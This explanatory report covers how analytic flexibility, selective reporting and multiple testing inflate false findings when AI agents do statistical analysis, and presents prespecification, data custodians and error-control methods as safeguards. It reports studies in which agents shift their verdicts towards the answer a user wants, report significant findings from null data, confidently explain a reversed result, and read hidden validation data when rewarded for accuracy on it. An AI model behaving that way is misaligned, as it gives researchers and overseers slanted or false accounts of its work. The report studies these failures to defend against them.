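Suppose an agent reports that a drug lowers blood pressure by 8 mmHg. Other agents then run 200 defensible analyses of the same data, and six of them find a reduction of 8 mmHg or more. The m-value is 6/200 = 0.03. This is the one-sided version, which suits a claim whose direction was fixed in advance. The researchers' standard definition doubles the smaller tail, as a two-sided p value does, and would give 0.06. With only 200 analyses, the estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of about 0.012. The real uncertainty is greater if several analyses come from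 the same agent run and resemble one another.

For the immigration question, the pool contained 4,392 analyses that had passed the AI review, and 71% of them gave a negative estimate. The range of the middle 95% of estimates was 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval from a single analysis, so the choice of analysis added more uncertainty than those intervals showed. One human team had found a negative effect more than 12 standard errors from zero, which is overwhelming by the usual standard, but its m-value was 0.03.

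A low m-value is a reason to ask why the analyst chose that method, but it does not show that the result is wrong. The unusual analysis may be the only one that handles some problem properly. A typical result can still be wrong if most analyses in the pool share a mistake.

### Who decides which analyses are plausible

An m-value depends on the pool, so whoever defines the pool strongly influences the result. In *The Agentic Garden*, a language model wrote the personas that generated the analyses, and another model decided which analyses had no major errors. That screening and a basic quality filter reduced more than 6,000 analyses to 4,392. A stricter reviewer or a different mix of personas would have produced different m-values. *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) points out that there is no "correct" set of analyses, and that adding many poorly justified alternatives can hide a real effect.

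*When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) makes this decision more visible. One agent lists the analysis options for a published study, and a second rates each option before anyone has computed a result. A valid option must have a theoretical justification, be statistically sound and not duplicate another. For ten management papers, this produced 1,857 options, of which the second agent rated 952 valid, 624 questionable and 281 invalid.

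The share of valid analyses that kept both the direction and the significance of the original claim ranged from zero in two papers to 78% for one claim in another. But these percentages depend on the agent's ratings of which analyses are valid. In three papers, the agent rated one of the original authors' main choices as invalid, and those authors might well object. Gao and Xiao warn against treating the results as verdicts.

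Knowing which choice matters is more useful. In one of the papers, the conclusion held in 58% of the analyses that used the published definition of the outcome and in only 2% of those that used an alternative. People who know the subject can then argue about which definition is better. Ideally they would settle this in a plan fixed before they see the results.

### The analysis and the verdict

An agent can also run reasonable analyses and then misdescribe what they show. Alizadeh and colleagues looked for this by recording each agent's estimates separately from its verdict on the hypothesis that immigration reduces support for social policy. When asked neutrally, Claude Code declared the hypothesis supported in two of 20 runs. When asked for the defensible results that best matched the hypothesis, it did so in 18 of 20. The average share of estimates that significantly favoured the hypothesis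 rose only from 19% to 26%, a change that could be due to chance. Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, went from three supporting verdicts to five.

Alizadeh and colleagues attribute Claude Code's shift mainly to a lack of commitment. Under the neutral request, 11 of its 20 plans contained an explicit rule for reaching a verdict, compared with eight under the confirmatory one. This difference can explain only part of the shift. Under the confirmatory request, 18 runs supported the hypothesis and only 12 lacked a rule, so at least six of the eight runs with a rule must have supported it. None of the 11 runs with a rule did so under the neutral request. A written rule is therefore weak protection if the same agent writes it after reading what the user wants and then applies it.

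*Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?* (Asher, Malzahn and colleagues, 2026) tested the same two products in 640 sessions on four studies that had found little or no effect. According to *The Agentic Garden*'s summary, ordinary requests and hints about the desired direction shifted the estimates only modestly, but more explicit prompting could get the agents to inflate them. An agent checked with one wording may therefore behave differently with another.

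Many users want an interesting finding rather than a particular answer. Gunsilius and colleagues gave four recent agents simulated data with no effects and asked for one compelling, defensible finding. The agents reported a significant result between 54% and 98% of the time. An analyst who ran independent tests and reported the best one would need about 15 tests to reach 54% and about 76 to reach 98%. The agents sometimes corrected for multiple testing, but this did not solve the problem because the data had already influenced which tests they counted.

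Gunsilius and colleagues' remedy works because an agent, unlike a person, can start again with no memory of its first attempt. They save the code for the reported analysis and run it on many random subsamples of the data. They then restart the agent on some subsamples where the p value is as low as the reported one and on others where it is higher, and count how often the agent chooses the same analysis again.

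For example, suppose the reported p value is 0.03, and the agent chooses the same analysis on 60% of the favourable subsamples and 25% of the others. If there were no effect, 3% of datasets would be favourable, so the agent would choose this analysis on about 26% of all datasets (0.03 × 0.60 + 0.97 × 0.25). Favourable datasets contribute 0.018 of that 0.26, so the corrected p value is 0.018 / 0.26, or about 0.07. If the agent had chosen the analysis equally often on both kinds of subsample, the p value would have stayed at 0.03.

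In simulations, this brought the false positive rate close to 5%. The method assumes that the agent describes its analysis accurately and that the test is valid. It also assumes that nobody changed the request after seeing results, so it would not catch a user who ran ten sessions and kept the best.

### Does a narrower spread mean less error?

Agents sometimes disagree less than people do. In the #fincap project (Menkveld and colleagues, 2024), 164 research teams tested six hypotheses on the same 720 million trades in European stock index futures. *AI “Errors”* (Huang, Menkveld and Yu, 2026) repeated the exercise with 158 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The middle half of the agents' estimates covered a narrower range than the human teams' on three hypotheses, the same range on one and a wider range on two. The agents also had fewer extreme results, with a narrower range from the 10th to the 90th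 percentile on five of the six hypotheses.

Much of this came from shared habits. On the two hypotheses for which Huang and colleagues describe the choices in detail, every agent measured change over time by fitting a straight-line trend, while about 60% of the human teams averaged relative changes. No agent removed or capped extreme values, but about a third of the teams did. The set-up may have contributed, because the agents had less reason to deal with outliers they could not see. Confidentiality rules prevented them from seeing the data, so they wrote code from a description and a local computer ran it.

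Huang and colleagues use "error" to mean a departure from the human results, because nobody knows the true answers. The agents probably did better than some human teams in at least one respect. Those teams averaged daily relative changes and compounded them over a year, which biases the trend downwards, and the agents avoided this.

Gao and Xiao's work shows how a narrow spread of estimates can mislead. They had 150 Claude agents, this time with access to the data, study ten years of trading in a large US stock fund. Agents that measured trading volume in dollars typically found that it rose 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares typically found that it fell 4.6%. When the team tried 35 Codex agents, 34 of them counted shares. The middle half of the Codex estimates covered 1.7 percentage points, compared with 10.7 for the Claude agents, but only because nearly all the Codex agents had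 picked the same measure. Someone who saw only the Codex results would not learn that another reasonable measure reverses the answer.

The average squared error of a set of estimates is their variance plus the square of their shared bias, so a narrower spread reduces error only if the squared bias rises by less than the variance falls. Suppose some agents' estimates have a standard deviation of 1 but centre on a value that is 5 too high, while human estimates have a standard deviation of 4 and centre on the truth. The average squared error is 1 + 25 = 26 for the agents and 16 for the humans. Averaging many estimates would bring the human figure close to the truth but leave the agents' figure about 5 too high.

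Researchers need data with a known answer to measure error directly. Allen and Peterson simulated hospital mergers that raised prices in some departments and asked 14 language models to estimate the effect. When the request was neutral, the newest models were generally the most accurate. Several of them, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, gave estimates much closer to zero when asked to show that prices had not risen. A slanted request can bias every run in the same direction, so the runs could agree closely on a wrong answer.

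The agents' shared habits also affect how to interpret m-values. *The Agentic Garden* found that 13.5% of the human teams' analyses of immigration had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected from random draws from the pool. Its researchers regard this as a sign of selective reporting. But human results may also fall at the edges of the pool because people make choices that agents don't. About a fifth of the human analyses used types of model that never appeared in the pool. Alizadeh and colleagues gave newer agents the same question and counted 32 choices that appeared in the human work but in neither agent's, including using data from six Eastern European countries. Rebuilding the pool with Codex gave similar m-values, but that is limited reassurance if both agents leave out the same choices. The excess over 5% probably reflects both selective reporting and gaps in the pool,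 and the published figures do not show how much each contributes.

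## Fixing the plan before the system can see the results

In clinical research, prespecification means fixing the question, data, tests and subgroups in a dated record before seeing the results, so that the results cannot influence those choices.

### How clinical trials do it

A drug trial usually has three planning documents. In the public registration, on a site such as ClinicalTrials.gov in the US, the investigators state the trial's purpose, who can take part and which outcomes they will measure, including the primary outcome they will use to judge whether the trial succeeded. In the protocol, they describe the design and the main features of the analysis. In the statistical analysis plan, they add technical details, such as how they will handle missing measurements.

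The main international standard is E9, a guideline on trial statistics from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which brings together drug regulators and companies. The US regulator, the FDA, published it in 1998. Under E9, a trial team must write the protocol before the trial begins. It must finish the analysis plan before "breaking the blind", which lets the analysts learn which patients received the drug. It must also keep formal records of when it finished the plan and when it broke the blind. Only analyses in the protocol or its amendments can count as confirmatory, and changing the primary outcome after unblinding is almost always unacceptable.

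E9 also requires a team to define its primary outcome precisely. If the team names only death, it could compare either the proportions of patients alive on a fixed date or their survival times over the whole trial. ICH's *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019) updated E9 with a framework for defining the estimand, the quantity to estimate. For example, the effect of being prescribed a drug can differ from the effect of taking it as directed, since some patients stop. Slides published by EFSPI, a European federation of statisticians in the drug industry, list planned or current revisions of related European guidelines on multiplicity, missing data and adaptive designs.

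Trial teams can still look at some of the data before they finish the plan. In a blind review, statisticians examine the patients' data without knowing who received which treatment. They can decide how to handle outliers or which records to exclude, but they can't see which decision would favour the drug.

The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on the investigation of subgroups in confirmatory clinical trials* (2019) gives the most detailed guidance on subgroups. It separates key subgroups, where there is some reason to expect a different response to the drug, from exploratory ones, where there is none. The team should list and classify both in the protocol. Listing a characteristic is not enough to prespecify a particular interest in it. If it were, a team could list 20 characteristics, wait for the results and then claim to have predicted whichever one stood out. The team should also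 plan how to divide continuous characteristics such as age into groups.

Regulators then check whether a difference in a key subgroup is in the direction the team expected. If there is no real difference, a test at the 0.05 level will give a false positive in that direction only 2.5% of the time. The team must also give its reasons for expecting that direction before it sees the results, because people and research agents both find it easy to explain a result they have already seen. Kucharski's agent, for example, explained patterns in random noise.

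### Does prespecification change the results?

The best-known evidence comes from heart trials. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements supported by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published later, only two (8%) did. Investigators had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

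Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular outcome other than the primary one, which suggests that registration contributed to the fall. If investigators had been free to choose the primary outcome after seeing the results, about half of the later trials could have reported success, close to the earlier rate.

Two other changes could also explain the difference between the earlier and later trials. Ordinary heart care had improved, which leaves less room for a treatment to help, and the institute had become more directly involved in running trials. Kaplan and Irvin found no sign that later trials faced tougher comparisons, since 60% of the earlier trials and 64% of the later ones used a placebo. They also doubted that a shortage of effective new drugs was the cause, because nearly all the treatments had been studied before.

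Their list of trials suggests another explanation. About half of the earlier trials, but only four of the later ones, judged success by a measurement such as blood pressure or artery width, which may be easier to change than the risk of death. Even among the trials that counted deaths, heart attacks and similar events, though, the share showing a benefit fell from seven of 14 earlier trials to one of 21 later ones.

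Registration and publication date coincide exactly in this sample, so the comparison can't separate the effect of registration from anything else that changed around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin make no causal claim. We would expect these results if registration stopped investigators from choosing favourable outcomes, but they don't show how much of the fall registration caused.

A plan also gives little protection if nobody compares it with the final report. Kasenda, Schandelmaier and colleagues made this comparison in *Subgroup analyses in randomised controlled trials* (2014). They had access to 894 protocols that ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada approved between 2000 and 2003, and found journal articles for 515 of the trials. In 81 articles, the trial investigators described at least one subgroup analysis as prespecified. For 28 of these (35%), the protocol mentioned no subgroup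 analysis.

Some of those 28 claims may still have been true, because 12 of the trials reportedly had a separate statistical analysis plan, which Kasenda and colleagues could not see. But the check was lenient, because a protocol passed if it planned any subgroup analysis, even if the article reported a different one.

Most of the plans that did exist were vague. Of the 252 protocols that included subgroup analyses, only ten (4%) gave an expected direction for any of them. *Evaluation of Planned Subgroup Analysis in Protocols of Randomized Clinical Trials* (Taji Heravi, Gryaznov and colleagues, 2021) found that the share had risen to 15% in protocols approved in 2016. Over the same period, the median number of planned subgroup analyses rose from three to six.

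Researchers can also leave planned analyses out of their reports. *A systematic review of comparisons between protocols or registrations and full reports* describes a study that compared grant applications with the published results. Researchers had omitted 103 of 149 planned subgroup analyses (69%), and 143 of the 189 they did report (76%) were unplanned. A plan therefore needs a rule about what to report as well as what to test.

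### A sample plan for a research agent

A plan for a research agent needs everything in a trial plan, plus details of the agent. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) offers a template for studies of AI agents, and much of it also suits studies where agents do the analysis. Researchers using it give the exact model version, because a provider can change the model behind a product name. They also include the prompt word for word and disclose how many prompts and models they tried beforehand.

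Vaccaro shows why such details matter with a test of anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to move towards a number they have just seen. She tried 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and other settings. Some showed stronger anchoring than is typical in people, some none, and some the reverse. A researcher who reported only a few combinations could have supported any of these conclusions.

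The plan below is for an invented hospital trial in which chance decides who gets a text message reminder before a first appointment.

| Item | What the plan fixes |
|---|---|
| Question | Do reminders reduce missed first appointments? |
| Quantity estimated | The percentage of patients who miss the appointment in the reminder group minus the percentage in the other group, with every patient counted in the group chance assigned |
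| Data and exclusions | All patients assigned from 1 January to 30 June. Remove duplicate records and patients aged 17 or younger on the day of assignment. Count a patient with no attendance record as having missed the appointment. |
| Subgroups | Key: patients aged 29 or younger against those aged 30 or older. We expect a larger reduction, in percentage points, in the younger group, which missed more appointments last year. Exploratory: sex and distance from the hospital. |
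| Tests | A two-sided test of the overall difference, and an interaction test, which directly tests whether the effect differs between the two age groups |
| Threshold | 0.025 for each of the two tests, to keep the chance of any false positive at 5% or less |
| Model | Exact version, settings and tools, with no internet access and no memory of earlier sessions |
| Prompt | Full text attached, including any standing instructions |
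| Number of runs | Three sessions write code without seeing the outcomes. A statistician compares the scripts and approves one, which runs once on the real outcomes. |
| Stopping rule | Stop when the script has produced both results. If it crashes, fix only the fault, record the change and run it again. |
| Reporting rule | Report both results with confidence intervals, whatever they show. List all departures from the plan, all pilot sessions and any other plans for the same data. Label everything else exploratory. |

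Fixing the number of runs and the stopping rule in advance matters more for an agent than for a human analyst, because a user could otherwise keep starting new sessions until one gave the desired answer. The age limits are exact because two agents could easily interpret "patients around 30 or younger" differently.

### Keeping the outcomes hidden

The date on a plan is little evidence that the agent wrote it without seeing the results if the agent could already open the outcome data. A simple solution is to give control of those data to someone outside the analysis, often called a data custodian. In the hospital example, the custodian removes the column that records who missed an appointment and stores it where the agent cannot read it. The agent can still see each patient's age, sex, distance from the hospital and assigned group.

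The agent also needs data to test its code on. The custodian can supply a copy of the outcome column with the outcomes shuffled at random among patients. The copy has the same overall rate of missed appointments and the same number of blanks, but any link with reminders or age is due to chance. The agent can use this copy to find bugs and decide how to handle blanks, much as statisticians do in a blind review. If there are several outcomes, the custodian should shuffle them together so that each patient's set stays intact.

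When the code works, the team files the plan, prompt and code in a registry that records the date. It can also file a cryptographic hash, a short string calculated from a file's contents. If anyone edits the file, its hash will almost certainly change. The custodian checks the date and the hash, runs the approved script on the real outcomes and records the time, so anyone can see that the plan came first.

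The system can still learn the outcomes. A column showing who received a letter about a missed appointment would reveal the outcome, so the custodian must look for such clues. An agent with internet access could download a public dataset such as NHANES, the US health survey, with its outcomes included. A user who has already seen the results can also influence the plan through the prompt.

### When the model has already read the results

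In a new drug trial, the team writes its plan before anyone has published the results. But research agents often work with older data, and the underlying model may have been trained on papers based on those data.

In *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (2026), an evaluation in a medical informatics journal, Wu and colleagues gave Claude the data behind a published study of 7,802 eyes treated for macular degeneration, a disease that damages central vision. In separate sessions without the data, they tested whether the model could report details of the study. It correctly gave the size of one patient group and at least one of the main results, though web search may have helped. It could not give the dataset's variable names or an unpublished statistic.

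The agent does not seem to have copied the published results, because its numbers often differed from the ones it could recall. But Wu and colleagues accept that knowing those results may have influenced the methods and variables it chose for its plans.

A plan may not protect against false subgroup claims if the agent writing it has already seen the trial's published results. Suppose a published trial report lists 20 subgroups, one of which shows a significant difference by chance. An agent that has read the report writes a plan for the same data and names that subgroup, with the correct direction and a plausible reason. The test will then almost certainly succeed, even though the agent never opened the outcome file and the plan was not backdated.

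The safest approach is to use data that was still unreleased when the model's training ended, and to block web access. When that isn't possible, the team can question the model about the dataset and attach its answers to the plan. This check can reveal prior exposure but can't rule it out, because training may have influenced the model in ways its answers don't show. Human analysts of public data have a similar problem, although they can usually name the main papers they have read.

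### Many plans for one dataset

A company would struggle to run 20 large drug trials and report only one, but an agent can write 20 plans in minutes. If each plan names one independent test at the 5% significance level and there are no real effects, the chance of at least one false positive is 64%. The user could then publish only that result, with its complete, dated plan.

Vaccaro recommends that researchers disclose their earlier attempts, but acknowledges that dishonest researchers can lie. A data custodian can offer stronger protection by releasing the outcomes for only one plan and publishing a list of all the plans received, but not when anyone can download the data.

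### A good plan can still lead to wrong code

A plan that fixes only the quantity to estimate leaves much of the analysis open, and Bertran and colleagues' agents reached very different conclusions about the same quantity. A more detailed plan can help, but only if the agent follows it.

Wu and colleagues tested this with 27 runs of Claude Sonnet 4.6. In nine runs, the agent proposed research questions. In another nine, it received definitions of three outcomes, such as the time until a patient's sight reached a good level, and had to write and carry out an analysis plan. In the last nine, it carried out a plan the researchers had written. The researchers compared the results with those of the original study.

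All nine of the agent's own plans chose the right type of statistical model, but the quality of the plan did not predict whether the code was correct. Two of the best plans led to some of the worst analyses. In one, the agent planned to treat eyesight as a continuous measurement, but its code treated it as a set of categories and crashed. In the other, the agent planned to leave the number of eye injections out of the model, but its code included that number. The least specific plan produced the right group of patients.

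Some errors were the same every time. In all six runs with two of the three versions of Claude that the team tested, the agent left out the same 184 of 5,978 eyes. It had used a strict inequality where the original study used a non-strict one, like writing "more than" instead of "at least". Someone who repeated the analysis and got the same number would have been falsely reassured.

The researchers' own plan solved most of this problem, and seven of the eight runs that finished had the right number of eyes. But the agent repeatedly included the number of injections in the model, although the plan excluded it and gave the reason. In four of the eight runs, the estimated hazard ratio for better starting eyesight was between 1.22 and 1.26, compared with 1.43 in the original study. A hazard ratio of 1.43 means that, at any given time, patients who started with slightly better sight were 43% more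 likely to reach the target next.

One of those four runs also got the direction of another result wrong. The agent reported that patients with better sight at the start kept good sight for a shorter time, called this paradoxical and explained it confidently.

The study tested one AI model on one dataset that people had already cleaned, and newer models may follow plans more closely. The original study was also an imperfect standard, because some of its variables violated an assumption of the statistical model. None of the agent's original runs tested that assumption, but the agent did such checks in 17 of 18 runs when the researchers explicitly asked for them, so it makes sense to list the checks in the plan.

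Someone also needs to compare the code with the plan before the custodian releases the outcomes. They can do this by running the code on a few invented patients for whom the right answer is known. In the hospital example, these could include one patient aged 29, one aged 30 and one with no attendance record. If the code wrongly puts the 30-year-old in the younger group, the statistician can correct it without knowing whether the change will strengthen or weaken the result.

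### Does a plan prevent exploration?

Researchers can fix a plan and still search openly for unexpected discoveries, because the plan determines only which results they can call confirmatory. Under E9, a trial team can investigate new questions that arise after unblinding, as long as its report keeps this work separate from the planned analyses. In the hospital example, the agent could examine hundreds of other patterns after completing the two planned tests. If it found that reminders worked only for patients who lived far away, the hospital would have an idea to test in a new group of patients. Alternatively, the hospital could let the agent explore part of the data freely and keep the rest for testing.

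Writing a plan takes time, and the analyst may later realise that another method would have been better. Vaccaro's template reduces this problem by allowing rules that depend on early results, if the researchers write them down first. For example, they might decide to use harder questions if the subjects of a pilot study get more than 90% right. Researchers can also depart from the plan later if they disclose and explain the change.

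Vaccaro also responds to an argument by the economist John Horton and colleagues that preregistration has little value when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. She says low costs make a plan more necessary, because they make it easier to keep trying until something works. Horton's argument is stronger for experiments on AI agents, where a sceptic can cheaply collect new data, than for searches of an existing dataset, where another analysis of the same 100 people is cheap but adds no new data.

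The lack of a plan is also not a good reason to ignore signs of harm. The European Medicines Agency tells its assessors not to treat the fact that a subgroup finding wasn't prespecified as a direct argument against it, and the agency is particularly concerned about adverse findings. If regulators dismissed every unplanned finding, a company that suspected its drug was less safe for older patients would have a reason to leave age out of its planned analyses.

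## Controlling errors while the search runs

A fixed plan protects the few tests that someone can name in advance. An agent that also explores will run many more. Several statistical methods can limit the resulting false positives. They differ in what people need to know before the search starts, and most fail without warning when an agent violates their assumptions.

### Bonferroni and Benjamini-Hochberg

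The Bonferroni correction controls the family-wise error rate, the chance of any false positive:

1. Count every test, and call the number m.
2. Divide the acceptable error rate, usually 0.05, by m.
3. Report only the results with p values at or below that threshold.

It works no matter how closely the tests are related, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances.

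In 1995 Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published a procedure that controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the reported findings:

1. Sort the p values from smallest to largest.
2. Give each one a limit: its rank times the target rate, divided by m.
3. Find the largest p value that is at or below its own limit.
4. Report that result and every result with a smaller p value.

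Here are both procedures at the 0.05 level, applied to the same ten p values:

| Rank | p value | Bonferroni threshold | Benjamini-Hochberg limit | Reported under |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.005 | Both |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.010 | Both |
| 3 | 0.017 | 0.005 | 0.015 | Benjamini-Hochberg |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.005 | 0.020 | Benjamini-Hochberg |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.005 | 0.025 | Benjamini-Hochberg |
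| 6 | 0.038 | 0.005 | 0.030 | Neither |
| 7 | 0.12 | 0.005 | 0.035 | Neither |
| 8 | 0.31 | 0.005 | 0.040 | Neither |
| 9 | 0.58 | 0.005 | 0.045 | Neither |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.005 | 0.050 | Neither |

Without a correction, six results would be significant. Benjamini-Hochberg keeps five and Bonferroni keeps two. The third p value is above its limit under Benjamini-Hochberg, but the method still keeps that result because the fifth p value is below its limit.

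Bonferroni suits a search in which a single false finding would have serious consequences, such as a hospital changing a treatment because of it. Benjamini-Hochberg suits a search for leads. Its 5% is an average over the list of results, so the weakest results are more likely to be false than the strongest. Benjamini-Hochberg also assumes that the tests are independent or related in certain positive ways. A stricter version works for any relationship between tests, but it would keep only the first of these ten results.

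An agent can easily undermine the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure by changing which tests are on the list. If it leaves out the four tests that clearly failed, m falls to six, the limit for 0.038 rises to 0.05, and all six remaining results pass. Adding tests can have the same effect. Suppose the agent instead keeps all the original tests and adds ten that confirm obvious facts, such as that older people are more often retired, each with a p value near zero. The result with p = 0.038 is now 16th of 20, its limit is 0.040, and it passes, although the evidence for it hasn't changed.

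Analysts often divide their tests into families and correct for multiple testing within each family. *Temporal Flattening in LLM-Generated Text* (2026), a comparison of human and AI writing, does this with families of 20 tests. This is reasonable if the analysts choose the families before seeing the results. An agent that groups its tests afterward can change which ones remain significant.

### The case against adjusting

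Some statisticians and epidemiologists object to these corrections altogether. In *No Adjustments Are Needed for Multiple Comparisons* (1990), the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman argued that routine adjustment makes chance the default explanation for everything, whereas scientists assume that nature follows regular laws. He wrote that leaving results unadjusted will lead to fewer errors of interpretation when the data are observations of nature and not random numbers. He also thought scientists should be willing to explore leads that may turn out to be wrong, because otherwise they will miss important findings.

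The argument has some intuitive appeal. A researcher who tested only the third hypothesis in the table would report p = 0.017 as significant. It seems odd that the same data should be weaker evidence because she also tested nine other hypotheses.

Sander Greenland and James Robins replied in *Empirical-Bayes Adjustments for Multiple Comparisons Are Sometimes Useful* (1991). They agreed with Rothman when the only aim is to report and interpret data, provided that readers give up the usual interpretation of p values as error rates. But people often have to make decisions based on a set of results, and for those cases Greenland and Robins recommended using the whole set to adjust each estimate, which typically pulls the most extreme estimates towards the average.

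Rothman's position is strongest when researchers test a modest number of questions, each with its own justification, and publish all the answers, so that readers can allow for chance themselves. The position is much weaker for a report that contains only the most striking results of thousands of tests, because selection makes those results look better than they are. Rothman also set aside the case where the data are random numbers, but Kucharski's dataset was such a case, and an agent can't tell this in advance.

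### When nobody knows how long the search will be

Bonferroni requires the total number of tests, and Benjamini-Hochberg requires all the p values before any result can be declared significant. But an exploring agent chooses each test after seeing the earlier results, and often nobody knows when it will stop.

One solution is to divide the error rate among an endless series of tests. The first test might get half of 0.05, the second a quarter, and so on, so the thresholds never add up to more than 0.05. But the tenth test would then have a threshold of about 0.00005, and the agent would soon be unable to discover anything.

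Online control of the false discovery rate avoids this by keeping a running allowance for error. Each test uses some of the allowance, and each discovery adds to it. The allowance can grow because the aim is to limit the share of findings that are false, so a longer list of findings can contain more false ones. In LORD, a widely used method by Adel Javanmard and Andrea Montanari, the test thresholds never add up to more than the target rate times the number of discoveries (or the target rate itself, if there are none). With a 5% target and 20 discoveries, they add up to at most 1. A test's threshold is its chance of giving a false positive when there is no effect, so this allows for about one false positive among the 20.

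*Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (Sargsyan, 2025) illustrates LORD with an agent that tries five ways to improve a program for classifying wines. The first p value, 0.00009, is below the first threshold of 0.00027, so it counts as a discovery and the next threshold rises to 0.00247. The second p value, 0.048, is too high, so the threshold falls to 0.00057. The third, 0.00001, passes, and the threshold rises again.

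Sargsyan proposes building this budget into the software that controls the agent. The agent writes code to improve the classifier, but a separate program runs the statistical test, compares the p value with the current threshold and updates the budget. The agent has no command for running a test without drawing on the budget. Meta's system also used fixed code to calculate its results, but its users could ask for as many seven-day windows as they liked. Under an error budget, each new window would count as another test and make the next one harder to pass.

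In a simulation of 2,000 hypotheses, 10% of them true, testing each one at 0.05 gave a false discovery rate of 41%. LORD reduced the rate to 1.1%, but it found only 29% of the real effects (about 58) instead of 64% (about 128), which is a large loss if the purpose of the search is to find leads.

The budget works only if the p values are valid. Sargsyan's original wine test treated overlapping parts of the data as independent. It gave p values below 0.0001 for three ideas, and all three passed LORD's thresholds. A valid test of the same ideas gave p values of 0.25, 1.0 and 0.125. When there was no real difference, the faulty test gave a "significant" result 37% of the time.

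LORD's guarantee also requires the p values of false hypotheses to be independent of the other results. An agent that tests one idea after another on the same 100 people breaks this requirement, because the results of early tests influence the later ones. Sargsyan therefore gives each hypothesis its own unused portion of the data, which leaves very little data per hypothesis when there are many hypotheses.

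The agent must also be unable to read those portions. To test this, Sargsyan told Claude Sonnet 4.6 where the file with the validation data was, rewarded it only for high accuracy on those data and told it to load any test data it could find. The model's code read the file every time, but the same code always failed to do so in a sandbox where the file did not exist. Under ordinary instructions, the model's code never tried to read the file. The sandbox, like a data custodian, can't protect public data. Sargsyan had also tested it only separately from the main system. An agent could also choose a weak baseline that makes any change look like an improvement, and the budget would not reveal this.

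### Adding up evidence with e-values

An error budget covers a stream of different hypotheses. An agent may instead test one hypothesis several times and stop when the evidence is strong enough. Ordinary p values aren't safe for this, because an agent that keeps testing until p falls below 0.05 will eventually reach that threshold by chance.

An e-value measures evidence in a way that allows this kind of stopping. It is a number, zero or greater, whose average is at most 1 if there is no real effect. It resembles the payout from a $1 bet that there is an effect. If there is none, the bet does not make money on average, and neither does reinvesting the payout in another bet. The chance of ever turning $1 into $20 is therefore at most one in 20, since otherwise the average would be more than $1. An agent can multiply the e-values from successive tests, stop at any time, and accept the hypothesis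 if the product has reached 20. If the hypothesis is false, the chance that the agent accepts it is at most 5%.

One way to convert a p value into an e-value is the formula e = 0.5/√p. Suppose three tests of a hypothesis give p values of 0.01, 0.04 and 0.09:

- 0.5/√0.01 = 5
- 0.5/√0.04 = 2.5, for a running product of 12.5
- 0.5/√0.09 = 1.67, for a running product of 20.8

The product passes 20 at the third test, although that test wasn't significant by itself. Any p value above 0.25 gives an e-value below 1 and reduces the product, so weak results count against the hypothesis.

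This flexibility makes the method more conservative. A single test would need a p value of 0.000625 or less to reach 20. Fisher's method, an older way of combining p values, would give the three tests a joint p value of about 0.002, which is much stronger evidence than a product that barely passes the 5% threshold. But Fisher's method requires that the tests be independent and their number be fixed in advance.

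Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, built this approach into a system called POPPER, after the philosopher Karl Popper. One agent designs a test of some consequence of the hypothesis, and another runs it and produces a p value. In one example, the hypothesis was that the gene ZAP70 regulates production of the immune signal interleukin-2. The first test gave p = 1.0 and an e-value of 0.5. The second gave p = 0.0088 and raised the product to 2.67. The third could not run. The fourth gave p = 0.00047 and brought the product to 30.78. (Multiplying the three e-values gives about 61, so the system seems to have counted the failed test as p = 1, which halves the total.)

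The team allowed a 10% false positive rate, so the threshold was 10 instead of 20. They measured the actual rate by shuffling the columns of the data to remove any real relationships. In three sets of problems, POPPER accepted 10.3%, 8.2% and 8.5% of the false hypotheses, and 58% to 64% of the true ones. A version that used Fisher's method accepted between 17% and 31% of the false ones. Nine biologists and statisticians who tried one set of problems did about as well as POPPER but took almost ten times as long.

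The guarantee has three conditions:

- If the main hypothesis is false, there must be no real effect in any of the tests either. Otherwise a test could detect something true but irrelevant and count it as support.
- Each p value must be valid given everything the agents have already seen. POPPER's design agent sees the names of the tables and columns but not the data, and the models must not have learned the data in training.
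- The decision to stop can depend only on results that are already in.

To enforce the first condition, POPPER has another language model check that each proposed test is relevant. When Huang and colleagues removed this check, false positives rose to 34% and 30% in the two sets of biology problems. Results also depended on the model. The team ran most of its tests on Claude Sonnet 3.5, but the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5 accepted 78% of false hypotheses in one set. Both models are now old, but the results show that the mathematics can't compensate for an agent that runs the wrong tests.

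### Choosing among thousands of hypotheses

POPPER's guarantee covers one hypothesis at a time. If an agent checks 1,000 false hypotheses with a threshold of 20, up to 50 could pass on average, and a report on those 50 would look well supported. A Bonferroni correction would raise the threshold to 20,000.

A less strict option is e-BH, a version of Benjamini-Hochberg for e-values, which controls the false discovery rate however the hypotheses are related. Suppose an agent may test up to 40 hypotheses and the target rate is 10%. It can report four of them if each has an e-value of at least 100 (40 ÷ 4 ÷ 0.10), or just one if its e-value is at least 400.

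In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind used e-BH to check patterns that AI agents reported in other models' behaviour, such as an image generator drawing cats of one colour too often in certain settings. When the agents relied on their own judgment, at least 40% of the patterns they reported were false under every method tried. Checking with e-BH lowered this rate to around the 10% target, but also reduced true discoveries by 36% on average.

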